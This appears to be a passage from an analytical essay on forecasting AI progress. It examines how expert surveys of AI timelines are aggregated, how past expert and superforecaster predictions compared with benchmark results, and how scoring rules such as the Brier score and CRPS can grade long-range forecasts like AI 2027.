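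In his recalculation, the averaged FAOL curve reaches 50 percent in 2110, close to the published 2116, but doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843. Most respondents considered FAOL nearly certain long before then, but a minority gave it such low chances that they held the average down for centuries. Averaging the years would be even worse. Among people who named years, the mean time until a 50 percent chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

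The choice between average and median affects the early and late dates in this survey more than the 50 percent date, which barely changes. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is better. He also combines the answers about HLMI and FAOL with equal weight, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. Combining them makes it harder for writers to pick the date they like, but 2073 is a compromise between answers to two questions that respondents clearly didn't treat as the same.

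The range of answers is more informative than any of these dates. For 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1 percent, and another quarter gave more than 60 percent. This disagreement is easy to miss in the 2023 survey's graph, which has a narrow band around the averaged curve. That band is a 95 percent confidence interval for the average, so it would shrink if more people took part, even if they disagreed just as much.

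### Uncertainty and disagreement

A combined forecast can be wide because individual experts are unsure or because they disagree. Suppose one expert's forecast centres on 2040 and another's on 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The uncertainty within each forecast gives a variance of 10², or 100. The two centres are each 10 years from their average of 2050, so disagreement adds another 100. The combined variance is 200, which gives a standard deviation of about 14 years.

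Two experts who agreed completely, both centring their forecasts on 2050 with a standard deviation of 14 years, would produce a combined forecast with the same centre and spread. Someone who saw only the combined forecast couldn't tell whether the experts disagreed.

In the 2023 answers about HLMI, individual respondents were very unsure, and they also disagreed widely with each other. The median date was 5 years away for a 10 percent chance and 50 years away for a 90 percent chance, which roughly indicates how unsure a typical respondent was. The date for a 50 percent chance varied between people by nearly as much, from 7 years away at the 15th percentile to 50 years at the 85th. Even readers who knew which expert to trust would probably still face decades of uncertainty.

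LEAP's experts also disagree about much narrower events. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 percent.

### From a conditional date to an overall one

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked panelists how likely it is that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then when they would expect this if it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance and a median year of 2050. The date is a conditional forecast because it assumes agreement before 2100, which leaves out the 20 percent chance of no agreement by then. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the overall probability.

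| AGI by | Chance if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the conditional chances of 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so linear interpolation puts the overall median at about 2057. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is 40 percent.

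The correction is only seven years because 80 percent is a high probability. If experts had given AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving before 2100, the conditional median could still have been 2050, but the overall probability would not have reached 50 percent this century.

The calculation treats the panel's median answers as one person's views, but those medians may come from different people.

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
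|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |

The median answers to the two questions are 80 and 50 percent, and multiplying them gives 40 percent. But the experts' median overall chance is only 16 percent. If B and C swapped their answers about 2050, B would have the median answer to both questions, and the median overall chance would be B's 40 percent, which equals the product of the two medians.

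The calculation works if the people who are most confident that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest. This is plausible, since people who believe in fast progress would tend to give both answers, but we can't confirm it from the published medians. Without the individual answers, "the late 2050s" is a more defensible summary than 2057.

LEAP's overall date of 2057 is the better one to compare with AI Impacts' latest survey, because LEAP's 2050 date assumes that AGI will arrive this century, while the survey's 2042 date for HLMI makes no such assumption. LEAP's overall date is 15 years later than the HLMI date, even though its definition of AGI leaves out physical work and should be easier to meet. The difference may come from LEAP's larger share of economists and policy specialists, its requirement that most panelists agree, or the way each survey combines answers. LEAP's date is still well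 before AI Impacts' 2098 date for FAOL.

None of these surveys asked about the narrow claim. LEAP's overall chance of AGI by 2039 is 20 percent, so the chance by the 2033 deadline must be lower. In the 2023 survey, the averaged HLMI curve reached 20 percent in 2031, while the FAOL curve didn't reach 10 percent until 2037. But a system that met LEAP's definition would almost certainly beat the median expert in all ten of the draft's fields, and the claim requires only six. Anyone who trusts the panel's vote should therefore think the narrow claim is at least as likely by 2033 as LEAP's AGI, and perhaps much more likely.

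### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. The moderate scenario lies between them. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality.

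On average, experts predicted that 23 percent would choose the rapid scenario and 28 percent the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as probabilities, which made it seem that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance.

Critics pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, and so gives rapid progress no chance, should still answer 23 percent if they expect 23 percent of the panel to see it as rapid. Another expert could also answer 23 percent, as the average share, if they see a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses the rapid scenario and otherwise expect no one to choose it. Similarly, a candidate whom forecasters expect to win 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning the election.

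One of the report's authors initially defended calling the figures probabilities. There is good reason to ask people to predict a group's verdict, since it makes it possible to reward accurate answers to a question that has no objective measure, but the answers still aren't probabilities. By early December 2025, the institute had corrected both the report and its online announcement, which now describe the 23 percent as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

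Critics also objected that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected AI to stagnate had no closer option, so the 28 percent may include some who expected much less progress than the scenario describes. The institute replied that it had asked only for the best match, and agreed to make this clear when presenting the results.

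LEAP's question about AGI doesn't have the same problem. Respondents estimate the chance of a majority vote, so the 80 percent is a probability.

### Early dates from people who doubt the test

A median date can also mislead when the forecasters don't think the event means much. ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI forecasts with that of superforecasters in 2024. In results published in February 2026, LEAP's median superforecaster expected AI to beat this benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The institute's blog post called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on progress in automated forecasting.

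Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that many people who gave early dates doubted that beating the benchmark would show much. The superforecasters set their baseline in a single exercise in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where access to data can matter more than judgement.

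Some panelists also pointed out that ForecastBench tests several systems every two weeks, so one could eventually pass by luck. The draft for the 2023 claim limits this risk by capping the number of systems that can enter each field.

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in this argument. Its blog post also mentioned disagreement about the significance of the achievement, so it was less one-sided than the complaint suggests. Not every superforecaster thought the benchmark would be easy to beat, and one wrote that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard".

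Still, Good Judgment is right that forecasting when AI will pass a test differs from forecasting when it will be better than people at the underlying skill. A survey about the 2023 claim could have the same problem, since an expert might expect AI to win in six fields by 2033 and still think the tests were poor. The organisers could ask for the probability that AI will meet the criteria by the deadline and the probability that, if it does, it will also beat experts on ordinary work outside the tests.

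## How expert medians have fared against results

Few ten-year forecasts about AI are old enough to check. One of the best documented comes from 2016, when the OECD asked 11 computer scientists whether AI could answer each question in its Survey of Adult Skills, which tests how well adults read and handle numbers. Three of them, Ernest Davis, Ken Forbus and Art Graesser, also judged which questions AI would be able to answer in 2026.

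### A ten-year forecast about an adult skills test

The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* breaks down the three experts' forecasts by question difficulty. In literacy, they expected AI to answer 91 percent of the questions at Level 3 and 80 percent of the hardest questions, those at Level 4 and above. In numeracy, they expected 86 percent and 40 percent at the same levels.

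Each of these OECD percentages is the share of questions that most experts with a definite opinion said AI could answer. It is not a probability or an expected score. Suppose all three forecasters think AI has a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly, and say yes whenever the chance is above half. The reported forecast would be 100 percent, although they expect AI to get only 60 percent right.

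In 2021, the OECD repeated the exercise with another panel of 11, six of whom had taken part before. This panel judged that AI could already answer 80 percent of the literacy test, up from 55 percent in 2016, and predicted that AI would answer all of it by 2026.

With four specialists in mathematical reasoning added to the panel, AI's rated numeracy fell by 14 points between 2016 and 2021, and by 35 points on the hardest questions. AI had not become worse at arithmetic, but the new instructions asked raters to imagine one system taking the whole test, and some of them pictured a general mathematical ability like a person's. Vasile Rus, who rated AI both times, lowered his average numeracy rating from 70 percent to 2 percent for this reason.

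The panel's membership had also changed, and its members were so divided that a single vote often decided a question. Among the six people who answered in both years, four gave higher ratings in 2021, and their majority verdict on the hardest questions rose from 20 to 60 percent. Even so, both the 11 general experts and the four specialists expected AI to solve the entire numeracy test by 2026.

The OECD doesn't appear to have published results from an AI system taking the adult test, so these forecasts can't be checked directly. The nearest substitute is PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, GPT-3.5, released in 2022, could solve 73 percent of the reading questions. By 2025, the OECD's *From PISA to AI* treated it as established that ChatGPT could outperform most students on such tests.

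The adult test is not especially hard. According to the OECD, the average adult answers about 50 percent of the literacy questions and 57 percent of the numeracy questions correctly. AI systems now solve most of the problems in FrontierMath, so the 2016 forecast of 40 percent on the hardest numeracy questions was almost certainly much too low. The 2021 forecast of 100 percent is probably closer, though a single error, such as misreading a chart, would make it false.

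The choice of forecasters may explain some of the 2016 error. Davis, Forbus and Graesser were the panel members most sceptical about numeracy. Their forecast for the hardest questions in 2026 was lower than the full panel's estimate of what AI could already do in 2016.

### The 2016 milestones, graded twice

In 2016, AI Impacts ran its first survey, asking 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a simple sorting program in Python or winning the World Series of Poker. For 28 milestones, the median date for a 50 percent chance was 2026 or earlier. For 15 of those, it was exactly 2026, ten years after the survey, which suggests that many respondents were choosing round numbers.

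In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared these dates with when AI reached the milestones. When he graded them in early 2023, the experts had been too early on six and too late on six. They had predicted AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it had just done so. The only milestone outside their 90 percent confidence interval was beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which they had been 90 percent sure AI would have done by then.

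Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, graded the same forecasts in February 2023 with a Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time earns 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything to happen 1.5 times as fast. Ten milestones had happened, and the experts had expected about nine.

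The two gradings agree on every milestone except the history essay, which Rethink Priorities counted as not yet achieved. The experts' score of 0.21 is barely better than the score of about 0.22 from giving all 32 milestones the same 28 percent chance, which also implies nine successes. The experts were right about the overall pace, but their judgments of which tasks were easier improved their score very little. Those judgments still had some value, since randomly shuffling the forecasts among the milestones gave a worse score of 0.31. Rethink Priorities also rounded most forecasts down to the nearest probability the experts had stated, which may have made their score slightly worse.

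Six of the ten successes were milestones that this method had given only a 10 percent chance, including writing Python code and answering open-ended questions. AI had progressed faster than forecast in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

Both gradings came three years before the largest group of predicted dates. Some of the later dates now look far too late. The 2016 respondents expected proofs worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and if the mathematical results that OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 hold up, that forecast was about 40 years too late.

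AI Impacts asked mostly different researchers the same questions in summer 2022, and their forecasts were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones happened earlier than the new medians and none happened on time or later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of happening so soon. The median date for winning at poker was 2027, although AI had already done it in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that the medians had put between four and ten years away.

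Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a moderately hard problem, whatever the current year is. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years, halfway between the six years expected if everyone did this and the zero expected if everyone had a fixed date in mind. On this account, the 2016 panel did well partly because its usual answer for a moderately hard problem, five to ten years, happened to fit the period that followed.

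### The 2022 tournament

Experts who spend longer on their forecasts or have a record of accuracy might do better. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

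| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes are better treated as one large surprise than as four separate ones, because better language models raised all the scores together. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probability for all four outcomes would have been about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The superforecasters were still more surprised than the experts, since they gave the outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, against the experts' 24.6 percent.

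The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So they didn't underestimate every technology. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in the tournament didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat the rule. This result combines all the tournament's subjects, and many of the questions were about things that change slowly, so it doesn't show that a trend line is the best forecast for AI. A trend line can still serve as a baseline for testing an expert median.

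An earlier contest suggests that forecasters can learn. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters in 2021 to predict progress on MATH. They expected a best score of 12.7 percent by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely. Sarma and colleagues report that the true scores were in the far upper tail of the forecasts. By the second year, machine learning researchers' predictions had improved, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Steinhardt's own second forecast was good. The next MATH result, 69.6 percent, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, slightly below his median.

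### The LEAP panel's benchmark forecasts

Scores on several of the benchmarks LEAP asked its panel about have already passed the median forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. Todd reports that the best score was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. As a panelist, he had predicted 32 percent for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's predictions.

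The test changed between the forecast and the result. The panel was forecasting scores on Tiers 1–3, which then had 300 problems, 290 of them private, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 295 in the corrected version. The problems are therefore nearly the same, but many of the official answers have changed. If a third of the old problems had fatal errors, as Epoch AI's review first suggested, even a perfect mathematician might have scored only about 67 percent on the old version, and the median forecast of 75 percent would have been out of reach however capable AI became. Panelists presumably assumed the answers were right, so the corrected test is closer to what they had in mind, and their forecast was years too late when judged by it.

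The comparison for LiveCodeBench Pro is weaker. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

A reader commented under the institute's post that the set had only 15 hard problems, so 33 percent means five solved. The 95 percent confidence interval for five out of 15 is roughly 15 to 58 percent. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them, so the new model added two to the total. The benchmark's problems also change every quarter, and a later set could be harder. But the forecasting question counts the best score on any set, so it will resolve at 33 percent or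 more even if later scores are lower. Todd gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53 percent, which would be eight out of 15, a difference of only three problems.

On METR's chart, the record 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP asked about it on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected the record to slightly more than double, to 3.4 hours, by the end of the year. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to the chart at 3.1 hours, which doubled the record in less than three weeks.

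Records rise in jumps when companies release models, so three weeks is too short a period to measure a growth rate. Superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts did. Their median date for an 80 percent horizon of eight hours was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. Reaching eight hours from 3 hours 6 minutes takes about 1.4 doublings.

### Why the medians came too late

One likely cause is that people extend benchmark scores in a straight line. Todd admits he made a version of this mistake by not fully appreciating that a rise from 2 to 4 percent can be as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, rather than from 10 to 12.

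Doubling the score is a reasonable approximation only when scores are low, since a score of 60 percent can't double. The formula that Ho and colleagues use for benchmark scores keeps the score below 100 percent because a fixed gain in capability multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by a fixed amount. Going from 2 to 4 percent raises the odds from 0.0204 to 0.0417, a factor of 2.04. Starting from 10 percent, the same gain raises the odds from 0.111 to 0.227, which is a score of about 18 percent.

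| Starting score | Adding two points | Same gain in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 12% | 18% |
| 50% | 52% | 67% |
| 90% | 92% | 95% |

The errors add up quickly. Suppose the best score on a new benchmark rises from 2 to 4 percent in three months. If capability keeps growing at the same rate, the score will reach 90 percent after a little over two years. Someone who assumes a gain of two points every three months would expect that to take 11 years.

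Forecasters also have to decide which trend to extend. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to the older rate. His forecasts often fell halfway between the two rates, but the faster one continued. Splitting the difference was reasonable given what he knew, so this is a somewhat different mistake from drawing the wrong curve.

Superforecasters may have done worse in 2022 because of habits from other subjects. They earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, where predicting little change is often wise. The tournament offers some support for this, since a rule that predicted no change did well across its 38 questions. On AI benchmarks, the same caution leads to low forecasts.

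Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation, because LEAP's experts had enough time to look up a recent score. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote an average of 92 words to justify a forecast.

### Forecasts that were close or too fast

A survey that the AI Digest ran for 2025 is the best evidence against the claim that forecasters generally underestimate the pace of AI progress. Its 421 participants came mostly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

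| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

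Two of the five benchmark medians were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. Forecasters could also give a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81 percent of these ranges contained the result, very close to the 80 percent expected from perfect calibration.

Half of these people expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than most AI researchers do. Their benchmark forecasts were roughly right, which is consistent with more cautious panels' forecasts being too low.

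The forecast of 88 percent for SWE-bench Verified may have been a good estimate of programming ability but too high for the score because the test was faulty. Before OpenAI audited the test, Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had limited the score, because earlier estimates put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent. Epoch AI also noted that the models it had tested had together solved 87 percent of the problems, though no single model had solved that many. OpenAI then found serious faults in 16.4 percent of the benchmark, and signs that models had memorised some fixes.

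One model release can move forecasts a lot, as happened with FrontierMath. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 raised the best reported score from 2 percent to about 25. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast in the AI Digest survey was about 30 percent too low among people who answered before this and about 10 percent too high among those who answered afterwards. The 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) overreacted far more. Their median in early 2025 was 65.7 percent, and the result was well below even their lower quartile of 52. Metaculus users had also overestimated the MATH score that Steinhardt predicted well. Their median on *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3 percent, and the result was 69.6.

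Leaders of AI companies have usually been the most optimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* summarises their dates for human-level or superhuman AI as 2026 to 2029, much earlier than its own experts expected. Todd thinks the leaders' forecasts were only slightly too early over the past 18 months. As a rule of thumb, he says that developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

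That is generous, since 18 months is three times as long as six. The same rule would turn a 2025 forecast of human-level AI by 2027 into a date between 2027 and 2031. Todd derived the rule from short-term claims about products and capabilities, so there is no strong reason to think it works over periods this long. The leaders' dates also rely on different definitions of human-level AI, and most haven't passed yet. So far, the record supports the leaders mainly on how fast models improve at measurable tasks.

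### Does a low benchmark forecast mean a low estimate of general capability?

The AI Digest's forecasters also predicted revenue, a measure outside the benchmark tests. They expected $16 billion, about half the true figure. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but this explains only part of the error. The more optimistic forecasters expected revenue to triple, and Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

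Revenue forecasts for 2026 have been low too. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that they had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast AI progress, underestimated the largest company's revenue. Forecasts of AI use at work were also low. Most LEAP panelists expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent.

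Mathematics is the strongest example because AI there seems to have gone from answering test questions to doing new work. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026. Mathematicians have not finished checking it, which could take years. Todd had given such a solution a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas. If the proof is right, that gap was much smaller than he thought, at least in mathematics.

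Some benchmarks, such as automatically scored coding tests, may favour the kind of work AI improves at fastest. Epoch AI makes this point about RE-Bench, where AI has passed the expert baseline. RE-Bench tasks are much tidier than real AI research, which can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. A forecaster could therefore underestimate AI's RE-Bench score and still be right about how long it will take to automate AI research.

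Forecasters haven't underestimated every outcome outside the tests. Most expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been none. The AI Digest's forecasters predicted that 2 percent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. Revenue is an imperfect measure of capability because it depends on how much firms will pay for a product that may still need constant supervision.

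In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast benchmark scores very slightly better than those who expected it sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the scores were a good guide to general capability, the people who expected HLMI sooner should have done better. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect much the same scores as the *AI 2027* forecasters, but much slower progress towards general AI. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no relationship with their views on the dangers of the rest of the century.

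The narrow version of the 2023 claim is about test scores. Expert panels have repeatedly expected such results too late, so this version is probably more likely to come true than a cautious panel would estimate. The broad version also depends on unclear goals, physical work and the pace of adoption. The panels' low benchmark forecasts are a reason to move its date somewhat earlier, but there is no good way yet to calculate by how much.

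## Checking the forecast before its deadline

The 2023 claim entered its fourth year in May 2026, and nobody can declare its narrow version false until 2033. A tester can still estimate whether it is on course by choosing milestones in advance, each with a date and a stated way to check it, and revising the probability of the claim as each date passes.

### What makes a milestone informative

Suppose a tester gives AI a 50 percent chance of being on a fast path, where the narrow claim comes true, and a 50 percent chance of being on a slow path, where it doesn't. A milestone has a 60 percent chance of happening by its date on the fast path and a 20 percent chance on the slow one. If it happens by then, the tester multiplies the odds of the fast path by 60/20, or 3. Even odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent. If it doesn't, the tester multiplies the odds by 40/80, and the probability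 falls to 33 percent.

| Chance on the fast path | Chance on the slow path | Probability of the fast path if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

A milestone is useless for testing a forecast if it is equally likely whether the forecast is right or wrong, however impressive it would be. Benchmark saturation is an example, because the *AI 2027* forecasters and their critics both expect it. Milestones are informative mainly when the result is surprising, as when AI misses an easy one or reaches a hard one.

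Outsiders must also be able to check the result. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for rethinking long timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI automating more than half of AI research. A tester could check the first by giving an AI such projects. Checking the second requires a rule for measuring how much research is automated, and only the AI companies have the data.

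In autumn 2026, METR investigated one company, Anthropic, from the inside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the 11-week investigation found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. A milestone that depends on such an investigation is hard for anyone else to verify.

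### Milestones that move together

Suppose the fast and slow paths start out equally likely, and each of five milestones has a 60 percent chance on the fast path and a 20 percent chance on the slow one. If the milestones are independent on each path and all five happen, each one triples the odds of the fast path, bringing them to 243 to 1, or 99.6 percent. If one advance, such as a much better model, produces all five, they amount to one piece of evidence and the probability rises only to 75 percent.

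Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If each of the last four milestones is only 1.2 times as likely on the fast path once the tester knows the earlier results, the odds in favor of the fast path are 3 × 1.2⁴, or about 6.2 to 1, which is a probability of 86 percent. Before each check, a tester should therefore estimate how likely the result is on each path, given what has already happened.

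In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) predicted when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. They used three methods, which extrapolated how much AI speeds up programmers, how much revenue AI companies earn, and METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo was struck that all three "independently" gave him basically the same answer. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, and the methods fed into the same model. They also concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasts would be.

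The experts' repeated underestimates of AI progress raise the same question. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author discussed them with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that some experts consider them a single correlated failure, because AI capabilities rise together. On that view, forecasters made one error, about progress from 2022 to 2026, and the dates they predict next won't necessarily be too late. Four years is a long time to explain by one piece of bad luck, but the misses certainly reflect fewer separate errors than their number suggests.

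### Three scoring rules

The Brier score, which Rethink Priorities used to grade the 2016 survey, is (p − o)² for one question, where p is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 or 0. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, for reporting 70 percent, and 0.30 for reporting 100 percent. Lower scores are better, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, which is what makes the rule proper. If the score were the plain distance between p and o, reporting 70 percent would average 0.42 and reporting 100 percent would average 0.30, so forecasters would have a reason to exaggerate.

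The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The 70 percent forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. This score differs from the Brier score mostly when something happens that the forecaster thought very unlikely. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance to AI winning gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. Because AI did win gold, their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, which are both very poor and fairly close together. Their logarithmic scores are 3.8 and 2.5. The logarithmic score is better at penalising overconfidence, but a single wrong forecast of 0 percent gets an infinite penalty, so organisers usually have to set a minimum probability.

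A forecast of a date or a benchmark score needs a rule that gives credit for being close. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecaster's whole curve with the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the answer is x or lower, y is the true answer, and the bracket is 1 from y onwards and 0 before it. With a forecast in whole years, the integral becomes a sum. Suppose the event happens in 2031:

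| By the end of | Forecast probability | Had it happened? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 20% | No (0) | 0.04 |
| 2030 | 50% | No (0) | 0.25 |
| 2031 | 80% | Yes (1) | 0.04 |
| 2032 | 100% | Yes (1) | 0 |

The total is 0.33 years. A forecaster who was certain of 2030 would score 1 year, and one who was certain of 2025 would score 6 years, because the penalty for a forecast without any uncertainty is the size of its error. For a benchmark forecast, the score is in percentage points.

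### One result, and no result yet

A single yes-or-no outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill under any of these rules. Suppose each event has a 60 percent chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 60 percent while another always says 90. The overconfident forecaster scores better whenever the event happens, which is 60 percent of the time. Over 20 independent questions, though, that forecaster has the better average Brier score only about 5 percent of the time. The outcome in 2033 will be one question, so it can't show who was good at forecasting AI.

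A count of successes can't replace a score based on probabilities. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and it has graded 69 of its past predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. Publishing the misses is admirable, but without probabilities readers can't tell whether 48 percent is poor, or good for a set of bold predictions.

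The absence of a predicted event is evidence even before the deadline, though the forecast hasn't yet failed. Suppose a forecaster gave the narrow claim a 10 percent chance of coming true by the end of 2026 and a 60 percent chance by the deadline. If it hasn't come true by the end of 2026, the chance that it will by the deadline becomes (0.60 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 56 percent. Another forecaster who gave 40 percent by the end of 2026 and the same 60 percent by the deadline should drop to 33 percent. The tester can also score both forecasters at that point on whether the claim came true by the end of 2026, which gives Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.16.

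Grading only the questions that have already resolved creates a bias. A question about whether something will happen by 2033 can resolve yes in any year but no only at the end, so in 2026 every resolved question of this kind has resolved yes. Forecasters who gave high probabilities will therefore look very accurate until the deadline. A fair record uses interim dates and counts every question whose date has passed.

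### Grading AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to grade a long AI forecast partway through. In it, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared what happened in 2025 with their own scenario. They calculated a pace multiplier for each numerical prediction, where 1 means progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. The gain was 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 0.19 of the predicted pace. A tester can also divide the predicted time by the actual time. If some level was predicted to take four months and took five, the pace is 4/5, or 0.8.

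The AI 2027 team estimated that progress ran at roughly 65 percent of their scenario's pace. The scenario came out in April 2025 and puts the takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, in 2027, about 21 to 33 months later. Dividing those months by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, which is the range the team reports. They then moved it to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly.

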